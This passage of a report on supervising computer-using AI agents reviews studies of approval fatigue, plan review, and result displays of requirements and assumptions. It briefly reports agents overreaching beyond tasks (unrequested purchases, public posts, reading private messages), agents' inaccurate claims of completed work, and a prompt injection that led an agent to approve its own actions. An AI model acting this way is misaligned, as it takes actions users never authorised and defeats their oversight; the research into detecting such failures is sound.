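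| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human testers added very little to the automated reviewer. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. Testers rejected about 15 per cent of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only about 5 per cent of those it let through, where a human check mattered most.

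Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something they see repeatedly, could explain this decline. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, so testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early. Habituation also can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the command, and others may never have thought reading requests was part of the job.

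Anthropic's data from ordinary use suggest the same. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. That proves little by itself, because most requests concern routine commands and even a perfectly careful person would approve nearly all of them. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. They may well do so, though many may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they found an error.

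Frequent requests also lead people to remove the safeguard. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. Sixty-two per cent had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the program not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

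The results may not carry over to computer-using agents. Most people find a shell command harder to interpret than "pay $400 to the city", so they might judge requests about web pages better. But the testers were professionals and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the problem with a deceptive page is hidden. The testers also had no project or money of their own at stake. Anthropic sells the product and published the figures to justify a change in its default setting. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent, and Anthropic does not report how often its reviewer blocked harmless commands in the experiment.

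Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In an update of 22 October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several paid plans, so the change extends beyond coding.

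### How software practitioners decide

A study by Salerno and colleagues helps to explain why experienced people approve so many requests. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee recalled that after a run of similar requests, "I stopped caring".

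Many interviewees felt the requests worked against the purpose of having an agent. One complained of having to click something every ten seconds, and another found reading and approving each request exhausting. Deadlines added to the problem. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said they wouldn't read anything, and would test the result and ship it if it worked.

About three-quarters of respondents checked more carefully when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent did so when the request was unexpected. Almost all were more willing to let an agent read something than change it. Some 61.7 per cent would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1 per cent would never grant root access, which gives full control of the machine. If a user would always refuse a type of request, the system could record that once and stop asking.

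Some agents use past approvals to predict what the user will allow in future. This is risky because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that learned from such approvals would treat the user's careless decisions as permanent permission.

The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and they described their own behaviour. People who say they read carefully may not do so under pressure. In the survey, 47.7 per cent reported careful reading, while 13.6 per cent of participants in Anthropic's experiment rejected a dangerous command. This gap suggests that self-reports may not match behaviour, though the two studies had different participants and questions.

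### Would rarer and clearer requests work better?

Defenders of approval requests can reply that this evidence comes from badly designed requests. Coding agents ask dozens of times a day about commands that are hard to read. People might pay much more attention to a request that came once per task, in plain language. The decline from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment supports asking less often, as does the finding that participants in Tang and colleagues' study examined Operator's occasional questions carefully.

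Yan's study comes closest to testing this reply. Its 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Every approval request described the action in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount involved.

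Each participant worked under one of three designs. Some approved or denied every action. Others saw only the actions that an automated reviewer passed to them. The rest set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four categories before the day began.

| Design | Average number of requests | Overreach approved when the participant saw a request |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
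| Automated review first | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Participant's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Fewer requests didn't make people more selective. With automated review, seven of the ten requests concerned overreach, and participants approved nearly half of those seven. Participants who wrote their own rules did worst, approving two-thirds of the overreach they saw. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the request appeared. They also approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions they had said "never" to before the session.

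The high approval rate in this group has no clear explanation. The group's members saw a request only where they had chosen "ask", and 19 of the 35 joined after random assignment had ended, although the earlier participants produced a similar result. Approving an action outside the task isn't always a mistake. Between 84 and 100 per cent of participants, depending on the design, let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might welcome. Approvals for reading private messages, which ranged from 35 to 74 per cent, are harder to see as reasonable.

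People who judged every action in Yan's study refused about 60 per cent of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Plain wording may partly explain the difference, but so may the number of doubtful actions, since seven in 18 would make people warier than a single bad command in a long session.

Yan gave every group the same wording and left the effect of changing it to future research. No published experiment appears to have compared a request like "The agent wants to click Continue" with a more detailed one while keeping the number of requests and the danger the same. Yan's study also took participants only about 11 minutes on average and involved no real money or messages, so it can't show how carefully someone would read a well-written request that arrived once a day for several months.

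## Showing the plan before and during the work

In plan review, the supervisor reads and edits the intended steps before the agent starts, rather than making a decision when it reaches a risky action. For the permit renewal, the plan might have four steps: sign in to the city's website, choose a one-year permit for plate KLM 482, pay with the saved card and save the receipt.

Four lines like these are much easier to judge than 40 clicks, because the user knows which car they want to park. A misunderstanding is also easiest to fix at this point. If the agent has picked the wrong car, the user can correct the plan in a few seconds, but after the payment they have to ask the city for a refund.

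Users can also add what they know to the plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. An agent might sensibly plan to look on Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step. The request was clear, so the agent would have had no reason to ask for clarification.

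Once the agent is running, the supervisor can check its steps against the agreed plan. If the agent opens a page selling breakdown insurance, the supervisor can see that this isn't in the plan. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that people may read plans more carefully than permission requests.

### How Magentic-UI works

Magentic-UI is an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that combines plan review with a live view and approval requests. A component called the Orchestrator directs several specialised agents, including one that operates a browser and one that writes and runs code. The Orchestrator treats the user as a member of the team and can assign them steps.

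The Orchestrator drafts a plan, after first asking a question if it judges the request unclear. Each step in the plan has a title, details and the name of the agent responsible. If the user asks for a spreadsheet of recent papers on computer use, for example, the browser agent would find the papers and the coding agent would create the file. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in the chat or request a new plan. The agents don't start until the user accepts the plan.

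Mozannar and colleagues chose to write plans in ordinary language. A plan written as a computer program could handle more complicated tasks, but fewer users could check it.

During the run, the user sees the agents' updates beside the browser. A progress bar shows how many steps are complete, and each step's actions appear under its heading. The Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan no longer works, the Orchestrator drafts a new one and asks the user to approve it. The user can pause the run, operate the browser and hand it back. The Orchestrator can also ask the user for help, but its instructions are to try the other agents first.

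Even after a user accepts the plan, the agents need approval for some actions. The developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, scrolling never does, and a language model decides whether a button click does. Users can run several tasks in parallel, with an indicator showing which tasks need their attention, and can save a successful plan for reuse.

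### Tests with simulated and real users

Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with language models playing the user. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web browsing, reading files and running code. Magentic-UI answered 30.3 per cent correctly on its own, and 42.6 per cent when the simulated user ran on a model more capable than its own. It answered 51.9 per cent correctly when the simulated user was no more capable than Magentic-UI but had extra information about each question, including a solution plan written by a person.

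This gain can't all be attributed to plan review, because the simulated users also helped when the agents got stuck, and answered the question themselves when the system gave no answer. The better-informed one did so in 18 per cent of tasks. Real supervisors also seldom have a written solution to hand. Mozannar and colleagues consider these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a person can step in at any time. That is true only if people step in at the right moments, and unlike simulated users, they can get bored or distracted.

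The researchers then watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. Each ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Participants gave Magentic-UI an average of 74.58 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, though only five of the 12 agreed they would like to use it frequently.

Seven participants edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Ten changed the plan during the run, with mixed success, and one complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Participants also found some plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step. Nobody used a version without plans, so the study can't show whether reviewing plans helped people prevent errors.

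Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake pop-ups and prompt injections. None worked with the protections switched on. When a fake browser update appeared, the system detected it, drafted a new plan and waited for approval. With the protections off, injected text got the agent to log into its own interface and approve its own actions. Plan approval therefore offers little protection if the agent can click "Accept" itself.

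### Sharing the work in Cocoa

In Magentic-UI, the user mostly reviews a plan that the agents carry out. In *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), the user and the agent edit and carry out the same plan. Cocoa's agent works inside a researcher's project document and searches a database of academic papers rather than operating websites.

The user selects a question in the document, chooses one of several proposed plans and assigns each step to themselves or the agent. For example, they might let the agent search for papers but pick the most important ones themselves. Symbols show whether a step is waiting, running, finished or in need of the user. The agent can run until it reaches one of the user's steps, or stop after every step so the user can correct the result.

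In Cocoa, planning continues throughout the work. After seeing some results, the user can rewrite the next step or take it over. If a change makes the later steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces them.

In a study by Feng and colleagues, 16 researchers compared Cocoa with a chat window connected to the same agent and found Cocoa easier to steer and no harder to use. Another seven used Cocoa for a week and valued being able to divide the work explicitly. The chat version had no editable plan, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of seeing a plan from that of Cocoa's other features. The stakes were also low, since researchers can repeat a poor search for papers more easily than they can reverse a mistaken payment.

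### Does taking part in planning improve the result?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo handled six everyday tasks by calling simulated services. One group could change neither the plan nor its execution. A second could edit the plan, a third could correct each action during execution, and a fourth could do both.

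The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's original plan was good and three where it was flawed. The table shows the share of participants in each group whose task ended with a correct result.

| Task | Original plan (out of 5) | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
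| Book a television repair | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Taking part in planning made no reliable difference overall. Editing helped a little with the currency exchange task, where the original plan could never succeed, but it made all three good plans worse on average. Participants deleted steps more often than they added or split them, and some found the plans too detailed, so they may have removed details the agent needed. Taking part also increased mental demand and frustration, and people who did so were less confident in the plans.

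In the study by He and colleagues, correcting the agent during execution helped most on the task involving a trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the agent often selected an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only someone checking that selection could catch the mistake. Across all tasks, about a third of the runs that started from a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result. The researchers conclude that involving users in execution brought more consistent benefits than involving them in planning.

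Their findings on trust are more worrying for plan review. Before execution, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, between 79 and 97 per cent trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group. In all four groups, trust matched the plan's quality only about half the time, as it would have if people had trusted all six original plans without reading them.

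Current agents use far stronger models than GPT-3.5-turbo and presumably make fewer planning errors, but that doesn't mean people have become better at spotting the errors that remain. The participants also had only a few pence in bonuses at stake, and might have read the plans more carefully if their own money had been at risk.

### Why a plausible but wrong plan wins trust

He and colleagues attribute the misplaced trust to how the plans looked. All were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that they mostly left the plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

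A person reviewing a plan naturally compares it with the request, but the two will usually match even when the plan won't work, because the agent wrote the plan from the request. The currency task required two exchanges, and the plan put both in a single step. The software could carry out only one action per step, so it left out the second. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet some participants who could have split the step didn't notice the problem. To find the error, they had to think about how the agent would carry out the plan.

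New users are poorly placed to judge a plan. One participant in Mozannar and colleagues' study reported being "generally quite lenient on the plans" because they didn't know exactly how the system worked. A sensible plan can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people who accepted wrong answers often justified this by saying the agent's process was reasonable.

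Claude Code users may reject so many plans because they know their own projects and can check a plan against that knowledge as well as against their request. Someone renewing a permit on a website they have never used doesn't have that kind of knowledge.

He et al. suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan. In the currency task, the user would have seen a step describing two exchanges next to an action that performed only one, which would have made the error much easier to see. This approach works only if the agent can predict its actions before it starts.

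### Keeping intent visible while the agent runs

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a robot's movement that people often confuse. A movement is predictable if someone who already knows the robot's goal would expect it, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the movement. In terms of probability, predictability concerns P(movement | goal), while legibility concerns P(goal | movement so far).

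Making a robot's movement predictable can conflict with making its goal clear early. Suppose a robot reaches for the right-hand cup of two that stand close together. A straight path is predictable, but for most of the way it could lead to either cup. If the arm first swings out to the right, the path is longer and less expected, but the observer knows sooner which cup the robot will take. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that this works only up to a point. When a movement departed too far from what people expected, it confused them and they became less confident about the robot's intent.

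Many of a computer-using agent's clicks are predictable without being legible. Suppose a supervisor looks at the screen partway through a run and thinks the agent is equally likely to be renewing a permit, changing an address or replacing a payment card. If all three tasks begin with a click on "My account", seeing that click doesn't change the odds. The agent can't exaggerate its movements to signal its goal, as a robot can, because the website determines the route and an extra click may have side effects.

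The display must therefore state the goal in words beside the current step. Text such as "Opening My account to find the permit due for renewal" lets the supervisor compare the goal with the request. Such a description is weaker evidence than a robot's path because it comes from the agent and may be wrong. The amount of detail also matters. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 agent systems and warns that too little detail undermines oversight while too much overwhelms the user.

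Even robotics research has not settled whether greater legibility leads people to make better corrections. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier work found that legible movement can draw more informative feedback from people, but its effects on feedback quality remain largely unexplored.

When the agent changes the plan, the supervisor needs to see the difference. Three participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study asked for such changes to be more visible. A complete new plan forces the supervisor to find the one altered line among several familiar ones. A better display would keep the agreed plan in place and mark what the agent has added, removed or reordered. With invented details, it might look like this:

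> Goal: renew the parking permit for KLM 482 for one year
>
> 1. Sign in to the city's website. Done.
> 2. Choose a one-year permit. Done.
> 3. **New, not approved:** open an account with the city's payment company and give it your phone number. The agent's reason: the site won't take a card without an account.
> 4. Pay with the saved card. Waiting.
> 5. Save the receipt. Waiting.

The agent should stop before the unapproved step, and the label should remain until the supervisor accepts the step. Otherwise, a supervisor who returns to the screen later may assume they agreed to everything on it. The same applies when software such as Cocoa rewrites later steps after a user's edit, because the user chose only the edit.

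The agent should pause for approval when a change to the plan involves a new recipient, payment or disclosure of personal data. If it reaches the permit page through the menu instead of the search box, a note in the trace is enough. The system also shouldn't ask the user to confirm a change they have just requested. Three participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study found such repeated requests excessive.

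Such a display depends on the software detecting when the agent departs from the plan. Magentic-UI's agents can take several actions within one step and change their approach after an error without returning to the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues report that agents often did more than the step described. A display that updated only when the Orchestrator changed the plan would not show these departures, so the software also has to compare each action with the step it belongs to.

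### Choices that appear only on the page

The main limit of plan review is that many consequential choices on an unfamiliar site appear only once the agent opens the page. The four-step permit plan does not mention automatic renewal because neither the user nor the agent knew that the city offered it. A supervisor could read the plan carefully, approve it and watch the agent follow it exactly, and still be charged every year.

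Plans for web tasks also tend to be short. Magentic-UI's plans had a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks its developers used. Plans this short leave most decisions to the agent as it works. When looking up prices in the aquarium task, the agent assumed that one participant didn't live in Washington State. A step such as "find the ticket prices" would have looked complete to anyone who didn't know that residence affected the price.

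More detailed plans would help only with choices that someone can foresee. A user who has encountered automatic renewals before could add "no recurring charges" to the permit plan, but they can't list every option on a site they haven't seen. Magentic-UI's plans also have no branches, so a step can't specify different actions depending on what the agent finds. Longer plans also take more time to check, and Mozannar and colleagues warn that editing them may become too much work as the number of steps grows.

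The agent can also explore before the supervisor approves the plan. He and colleagues propose a trial run, after which the user would review the simulated results and decide whether to revise the plan or take part in carrying it out. On a live website, the agent can rehearse only up to the first action that changes something. For the parking permit, it could get as far as the order summary. There it could find the renewal box and add it to the plan, provided it read the part of the page below the "Continue" button.

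## Showing the result against requirements and assumptions

A supervisor can judge the agent's result instead of reviewing its plan beforehand. A display for this lists the requirements, marks whether the result meets each one, and shows the assumptions the agent made. A requirement is a condition that someone can state in advance, such as that a train ticket must be for a Friday. An assumption is a choice that affects the result but that nobody specified, such as buying a museum membership without guest passes.

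The user of the permit website wants a one-year permit for the right car, and cares about the agent's steps only if they affect that result. A good plan doesn't guarantee a good result, as He and colleagues found. Requirements come from the user's own request, so the user can judge whether the result meets them without knowing the website or how the agent works. There are also few requirements, perhaps four for a run of 40 clicks, and the user has to check them only once.

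Listing assumptions matters because agents usually carry on when a request leaves something out. In *AM-Bench* (2026), omitting or blurring a task's constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 percentage points, but lowered compliance with those constraints by 73 points. A user would therefore learn very little from a message that the task is complete. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated scenarios in which a simple request had unstated constraints that the agent could discover by exploring. The best model passed 48.3 per cent. Newer models may do better, but *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an agent that always finds a valid answer can miss a need that a particular user never mentioned.

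### The aquarium tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026) is the closest test of this view. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most at Microsoft Research, ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

The first study examined the existing trace, which describes every action in text and links it to screenshots. Participants ran the same pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks as in Mozannar and colleagues' study, and the two papers seem to draw on the same sessions. Among the attempts that finished, the person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9, the tuna recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium tickets in 10 of 12.

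The errors were small and easy to overlook. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items going into the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent saw the heading of the appetiser section and never scrolled down to the recipes.

For the aquarium, participants asked how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save over four visits by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. The agent's most common error was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it, which happened in six runs. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

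The agent also had to decide whether the family lived in Washington State. According to the Seattle Aquarium's *FAQ Navigation*, adults have to show photo ID with a Washington address to get the daily resident price. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they weren't residents. Magentic-UI prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

The calculation shows why this matters:

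saving = 4 × (day tickets for the family) − (annual passes)

Suppose, using invented prices, that day tickets for the whole family cost $100 per visit, or $80 for state residents, and that passes cost $340. Over four visits, a family from outside the state saves $60 by buying the passes, while a resident family loses $20. Both calculations are correct and use prices from the aquarium's own site, so checking the sums or the sources wouldn't reveal a wrong assumption about where the family lives.

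The agent's assumption seems to have followed from the page's layout. On the aquarium's site, a visitor ticks a box to claim residency, and Magentic-UI consistently assumed the user was not a resident. The Seattle Children's Museum shows all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed the user was a resident. In the permit example too, the agent leaves a setting as it finds it, so the website in effect determines the choice.

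Some choices had no right answer. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. The user has to make a choice like that, so they need to know it exists. Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and went back to the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. One saw that the agent wasn't on the official website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

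### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising a finished run. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design gave the answer in a short text that linked names and actions to screenshots. The specification listed requirements, with a tick beside each completed one, and then assumptions. The full trace was always available.

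Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the first study. The researchers asked participants to imagine returning to a finished task they had set earlier, then to say whether the answer was correct. Participants judged three tasks with each design, and the agent had got two of the three wrong.

| Summary | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time per task |
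|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification may have improved accuracy partly by leading people to check the evidence, which may also explain why they took longer. Participants took about two minutes longer with the specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with citations. One participant found the specification "not intuitive at all" and said they mainly had to check the whole run themselves.

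The comparison is also rough. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgments out of 23. Each design had its own tasks, so the errors under the specification may have been easier to find. For some tasks the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as correct. They decided this during the study, but before they analysed the results.

The participants' explanations are more informative than the scores, especially those of people who trusted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this trust because it shows which steps the agent took but not how well it carried them out. A box for reading hiking reviews looks the same whether or not the agent understood them correctly.

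People can use a flowchart of the agent's steps to notice when one is missing. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant correctly rejected its answer because the flowchart didn't show the agent checking whether the reviewers had children. But when the flowchart included every expected step, people had a reason to stop looking for problems.

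Evidence could have the same effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others didn't open all the screenshots, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they hadn't. Even so, participants disliked losing sight of the process altogether, and one said the context in the specification was "very torn apart". On average, participants ranked the specification first overall, but the eight whom the researchers asked about checking ranked the full trace first for that purpose.

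### Requirements linked to the trace

For the third study, the researchers combined these elements in a new interface that kept the full trace and showed the list of requirements and assumptions below it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Selecting an item scrolled the trace to the relevant text and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot.

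Twelve new participants judged eight finished runs, four with the existing trace and four with the new interface, in balanced order. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per run and could use a browser freely.

| | Existing trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
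| Confidence when recognising a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of individual results. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was 1.18 points higher with the new interface, and the spread was about 1.35 points. Dividing the difference by the spread gives 0.88, which a correction for small samples reduces to roughly the reported 0.85. By the convention the researchers used, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

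The intervals, which give the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, are very wide. People may have found errors much faster or slightly more slowly with the new interface. The increase in misplaced confidence could be very large or close to zero. The published figures imply that the confidence comparison rests on 22 judgments from at most 12 people, so even its wide interval may understate the uncertainty.

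The same figures imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the existing trace and 13 of the 24 with the new interface. The four-point difference in overall accuracy arose because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the existing trace and none with the new interface. In this small sample, listing the requirements and assumptions helped people find errors sooner but didn't help them find more.

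Two features of the study may have worked against the new interface. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which could have narrowed the difference between the interfaces. The researchers also wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own claims, so if the agent wrongly claimed in the trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. The study therefore tested a well-organised version of the agent's account, and a list based on independent checks might do better. But software that generated the list automatically would make mistakes that careful researchers didn't.

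### What the list should show

The studies support some specific choices about the list, though they don't show that it improves accuracy. The clearest support is for separating unknown requirements from contradicted ones. In the second study, an empty box could mean either that the agent had found nothing or that it had got something wrong, and participants asked for a way to tell the two apart. If the youth price is unknown, the user can look it up, but if the price comes from the wrong aquarium, they need to reject the answer.

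The list should also show what the agent looked for but didn't find, and where it didn't look. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the other designs made the result seem more certain than it was. In the third study, every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One task asked which members of Apple's board hadn't held top executive posts at their companies when they joined. The agent named only one of the three people who qualified, and checking that person wouldn't reveal that the other two were missing. As one participant said of the agent's search, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

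Each item also needs a link to its evidence, which may come from much earlier in the run. In one case from *VeriCUA* (2026), a system in which software checks each requirement and cites evidence for its verdict, the agent's recommendation of a park read well, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer one. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 recorded web tasks and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average run contained anything needed to check the answer. The evidence is therefore hard to find in a full log, among the scrolling, failed attempts and irrelevant pages.

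For the aquarium, a list along these lines might read as follows, with invented details:

An agent that compares aquarium passes with day tickets could tell a user that passes save their family $60 over four visits, then mark each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. The annual pass price for two adults and two children is marked as met, as is the adult day price, each with a link to the relevant page. The youth day price is unknown because the agent didn't find it and used an estimate. The requirement that all prices come from the aquarium's own site is contradicted because the adult price came from a ticket reseller. The agent also lists its assumptions: the family doesn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different day price, and all four visits are on days with the same price. Finally, it notes that it didn't try choosing a date in the ticket calendar, where the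 youth price may appear.

Each new task needs its own list, and in practice software will write it. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe what goes wrong when a language model writes the list. Their system grades agents' work for testing and training, but the same problems would arise in writing a list for a supervisor. Models often add requirements that the user never stated. A model that writes the list and grades the work in a single step also tends to choose requirements that fit what the agent did, so the researchers have it write the list from the request alone, before it sees the run. Some requirements are conditional, such as buying ordinary blueberries if organic ones have sold out, and the system leaves these open until it knows whether the condition holds. In the researchers' experience, getting the list right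 accounted for about half of the improvement in the system's agreement with human judges.

The agent could get a one-year parking permit for the right plate, make the payment and save the receipt, all as requested, but with automatic renewal switched on. Even a perfect list of requirements would miss this problem. Rosset and colleagues found that nobody can list every unwanted side effect in advance, so their system checks the run a second time for things the user didn't request, such as an added warranty.

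The renewal would naturally go in the list of assumptions, but an agent can report only the assumptions it knows it made. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to vague requests into asking a question, stating an assumption, and showing no sign of noticing the gap. An agent that responds in the last way would produce a short, tidy list. Two participants in the third study reasonably thought that an overview with few or no assumptions was probably missing something.

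### False confidence from green ticks

The main objection to this kind of display is that a column of green ticks looks like proof that someone has checked the work. One participant in the third study said that the agent seemed "100% confident [with] the check mark". Another approved a result because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense to them, so the display did not prevent the familiar mistake of trusting a result because the process seems reasonable. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

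Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that wrongly ticked requirements contributed to the misplaced confidence. They can't confirm this from their study, because the new interface also added highlights, links and a short summary, any of which could have made people more confident. Confidence helps users when the answer is right, but the danger is that they become more confident without getting better at spotting errors, and so have less reason to look again before buying the passes.

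The obvious remedy is to replace the tick with something the user can examine. Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, which finds the pages the agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's searches and filters in place and the evidence highlighted in red. In one example, the agent had searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the user could correct the location on the page and see the right results.

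Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and a conventional display of the answer, its sources and the trace for another four. Among tasks they got right, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without it. Accuracy was 82.1 per cent with HANSEL and 75.0 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with HANSEL, participants failed to give the correct answer about a third of the time when the agent was wrong. Their confidence was 6.05 out of seven with HANSEL and 4.82 without it. Some participants used the real pages HANSEL showed to investigate for themselves, but others only confirmed that the agent had done what they expected. Showing these pages made checking quicker, as the list of requirements had, but raised confidence more than the accuracy results justified.

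The text beside the tick may also affect how much people rely on the agent. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI answers about documents. Relevant passages and explanations written by a language model both made checking faster without making it less accurate. But compared with having only the document, people relied on the AI more when they saw the explanations and less when they saw the passages. This suggests that a requirement such as "adult day price" should appear with the line from the ticket page instead of the agent's explanation of why it has met the requirement.

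Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an answer, for example by delaying it or having the user make a judgment first. A display could hide its ticks until the user had said which ticket price applied to them. According to earlier experiments summarised in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), making people engage with a task before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance but takes more effort. *VArify* (2026) notes that these measures encourage reflection but don't show where the fault is. For example, a user who pauses over the aquarium answer still has to think of residency themselves.

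Zhang and colleagues propose directing attention to the steps where agents are most often wrong, rather than to every item equally. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) offers some support, citing research in three domains where telling people how an AI system tends to fail helped them catch its errors. In the aquarium example, the display might show the estimated youth price at the top and keep the confirmed prices collapsed.

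An assumption is also easier to judge if the user can see how it changes the result. A Washington State resident may skim past "You don't live in Washington State", but "Visitors save $60; residents lose $20" is much harder to ignore. *Agentic Path Maps* tested a version of this idea with 48 people and an agent that analysed data. Participants stated what they believed about a question, saw either one analysis with an extreme result or several analyses that made different reasonable choices, and then stated their belief again. Those who saw the alternatives relied less on the extreme result, although they found the material harder to take in. Showing nine alternatives was little better than showing three. Participants rarely suggested a different analysis on their own.

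This is the most promising remedy for unstated assumptions, but it comes from data analysis, where trying another path is harmless. Although an agent can look up both aquarium prices, it can't buy two permits to show the user how they differ. For an action that changes something, it would have to predict the outcome of the alternative from information on the website.

### Progress as requirements met

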